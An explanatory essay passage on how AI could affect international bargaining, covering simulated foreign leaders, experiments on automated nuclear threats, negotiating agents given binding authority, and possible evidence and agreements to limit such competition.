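The CIA has built a tool that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. A New York Times report, carried by The Star in January 2025, quotes the agency's technology chief on how quickly and cheaply the agency built it. The report gives no evidence that the virtual leaders answer as the real ones would.

If such copies became accurate, they could make war either less or more likely, as Fearon's model shows. In the earlier example, state A can safely demand 0.7 of a disputed prize, or risk war by demanding 0.9, which state B accepts only if its cost of war is high. A does better on average with the riskier demand whenever it thinks B's cost is more than 50 percent likely to be high.

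If A now gets a copy of B's leader that correctly identifies B's cost 90 percent of the time, whether that cost is high or low, the effect depends on what A believed beforehand.

| A's initial belief that B's cost is high | Risk of war without the copy | Risk of war with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 4% |
| 40% | 0% | 6% |

In the first case, A would have demanded 0.9 without the copy and risked war whenever B's cost was low. With the copy, A usually asks for less when B's cost is low. In the second case, uncertainty had kept A cautious. The copy makes A confident enough to demand 0.9 when B looks weak, which leads to war when the copy is wrong. A high-cost B also loses, because it now usually has to give up 0.9 instead of 0.7.

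*Automatic Diplomatic* uses Taiwan to illustrate the second danger. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would defend the island, partly to deter China from invading. If China could simulate American leaders accurately and expected a weak response, the ambiguity would no longer deter it. As an example of the benefit, the essay describes how India might share an estimate of a war over Kashmir with Pakistan, which could check the figures with its own system and then negotiate. But the essay acknowledges that without the estimate, the status quo might have continued without a war.

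Leaders who know that rivals are simulating them will try to be harder to simulate. In the Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* (2024), Gerald McMahon suggests they might restrict access to records of what they say, flood the public record with misleading material, or accept a short-term loss in a trade deal to hide a long-term plan. He also thinks better understanding might bring transparency and stability. Both could happen at once, with allies understanding each other better and rivals concealing more.

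An inaccurate simulation of a foreign leader may be worse than none if officials trust it. If the CIA's version of a foreign president backs down more easily than the real one would, analysts could conclude that a hard demand is safe. This risk exists even if agents transfer poorly to real diplomacy, because officials can act on a bad prediction as readily as on a good one.

### Threats that nobody can withdraw

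A threat is more credible if the person making it can't change their mind, and giving the decision to a machine is one way to arrange this. The Soviet Union partly automated the decision to retaliate with a system called Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

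*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026; earlier version posted as *Out of the Loop Again*, 2025) tested whether full automation would make a nuclear threat more effective. People in the United Kingdom read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO sends missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically when it detects a NATO attack. The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked, and whether Britain should join the attack.

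| Sample | Effect of automation on expected nuclear use | Effect on support for crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear effect |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear effect | About 9 points lower |

In the 2023 sample, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, and 10.9 percent did when it was not. For the later samples, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which made the two versions more alike and the test harder.

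Automation made members of Parliament more willing to back down, which is puzzling because they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent with or without it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for a computer, or may have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Each politician also read both versions, so the contrast may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected, but such a hint should also have raised their estimate for the automated version.

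In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the same researchers call the effects "meaningful but modest". The experiment also removed the hardest practical problem, confirming that the system is on, by telling respondents that intelligence agencies had already done so. In a real crisis, Russia would be unlikely to show anyone the code, and it could falsely claim that the system was on. The researchers had also expected a backlash, but in the 2023 sample automation did not clearly increase support for military spending or make Russia seem more threatening, perhaps because people already considered it very threatening.

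People in the 2023 sample also put the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher with automation. That fear may help the state making the threat, but the danger is real and would grow if both sides automated. If two systems each had a 1 percent chance of a false launch in any month of a crisis, the chance of at least one false launch over a year would be about 21 percent.

A negotiating agent could make a similar commitment with much less at stake. In the fishing dispute, the first state could give its agent sole authority for the season and tell it to refuse anything under 50,000 tonnes. If the second state believes this, it should give in, because it would concede up to 55,000 rather than have no deal. But the second state could also give its own agent sole authority and tell it to concede no more than 40,000. The agents would then fail to agree, and the states would together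 lose the 25,000 tonnes a deal would have been worth. The tactic works only for a state that commits first and can prove it, so it encourages states to commit quickly and rigidly. A ministry that keeps the right to overrule its agent loses this advantage but can still accept a deal its agent would refuse.

### What would count as evidence

Procurement would show whether governments that believe in negotiating agents are investing in them. The strongest sign of a race would be contracts for agents that advise one side in live talks, especially if the budget requests cited a rival's agent. Spending on translation or document search would be weak evidence, because ministries would want those tools even if they had no rivals. Cancelled contracts would be evidence against a race. The commenter who answered van der Weij in 2022 predicted that governments would realise such AI was useless in real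 diplomacy, and if ministries test agents and drop them, they would no longer hold the belief that drives the race.

The written rules on how officials may use negotiating agents would be better evidence of whether the agents intensify competition between states. Rules that let an agent make offers without approval, or that require matching a rival's response time, would support the claim that they do. A rule requiring a minister to approve every threat would weaken it.

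Changes in how states bargain would be the most direct evidence that agents intensify competition, but also the hardest to interpret. Researchers could compare similar talks, such as those over tax treaties or catch quotas, before and after one side adopted an agent. More deadlocks, harsher opening demands and less sharing of information would fit the view that agents intensify competition, whereas quicker deals on terms that both parties keep would fit the view that they find joint gains. A few such cases wouldn't settle the question, because governments adopt new tools at the same time as they change ministers and policies.

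Agreed rules would show that states can limit the competition, and there is a precedent for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that President Biden and President Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have authority over nuclear decisions. Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, who would like a binding treaty but concede that verifying it might be impossible. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said in July 2026 it was willing to work with the United States on an AI consensus between the two countries' leaders, but the article doesn't specify what that consensus contains.

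Horowitz has proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" for military systems, modelled on Cold War agreements about encounters at sea and in the air. It would aim to prevent accidents, a goal rivals can share even while they compete. A version for diplomacy could require governments to disclose when an agent is writing their messages and whether a person can overrule it. No two states are known to have agreed to this. If some did, they might still hide their agents in talks where secrecy would give them an advantage.
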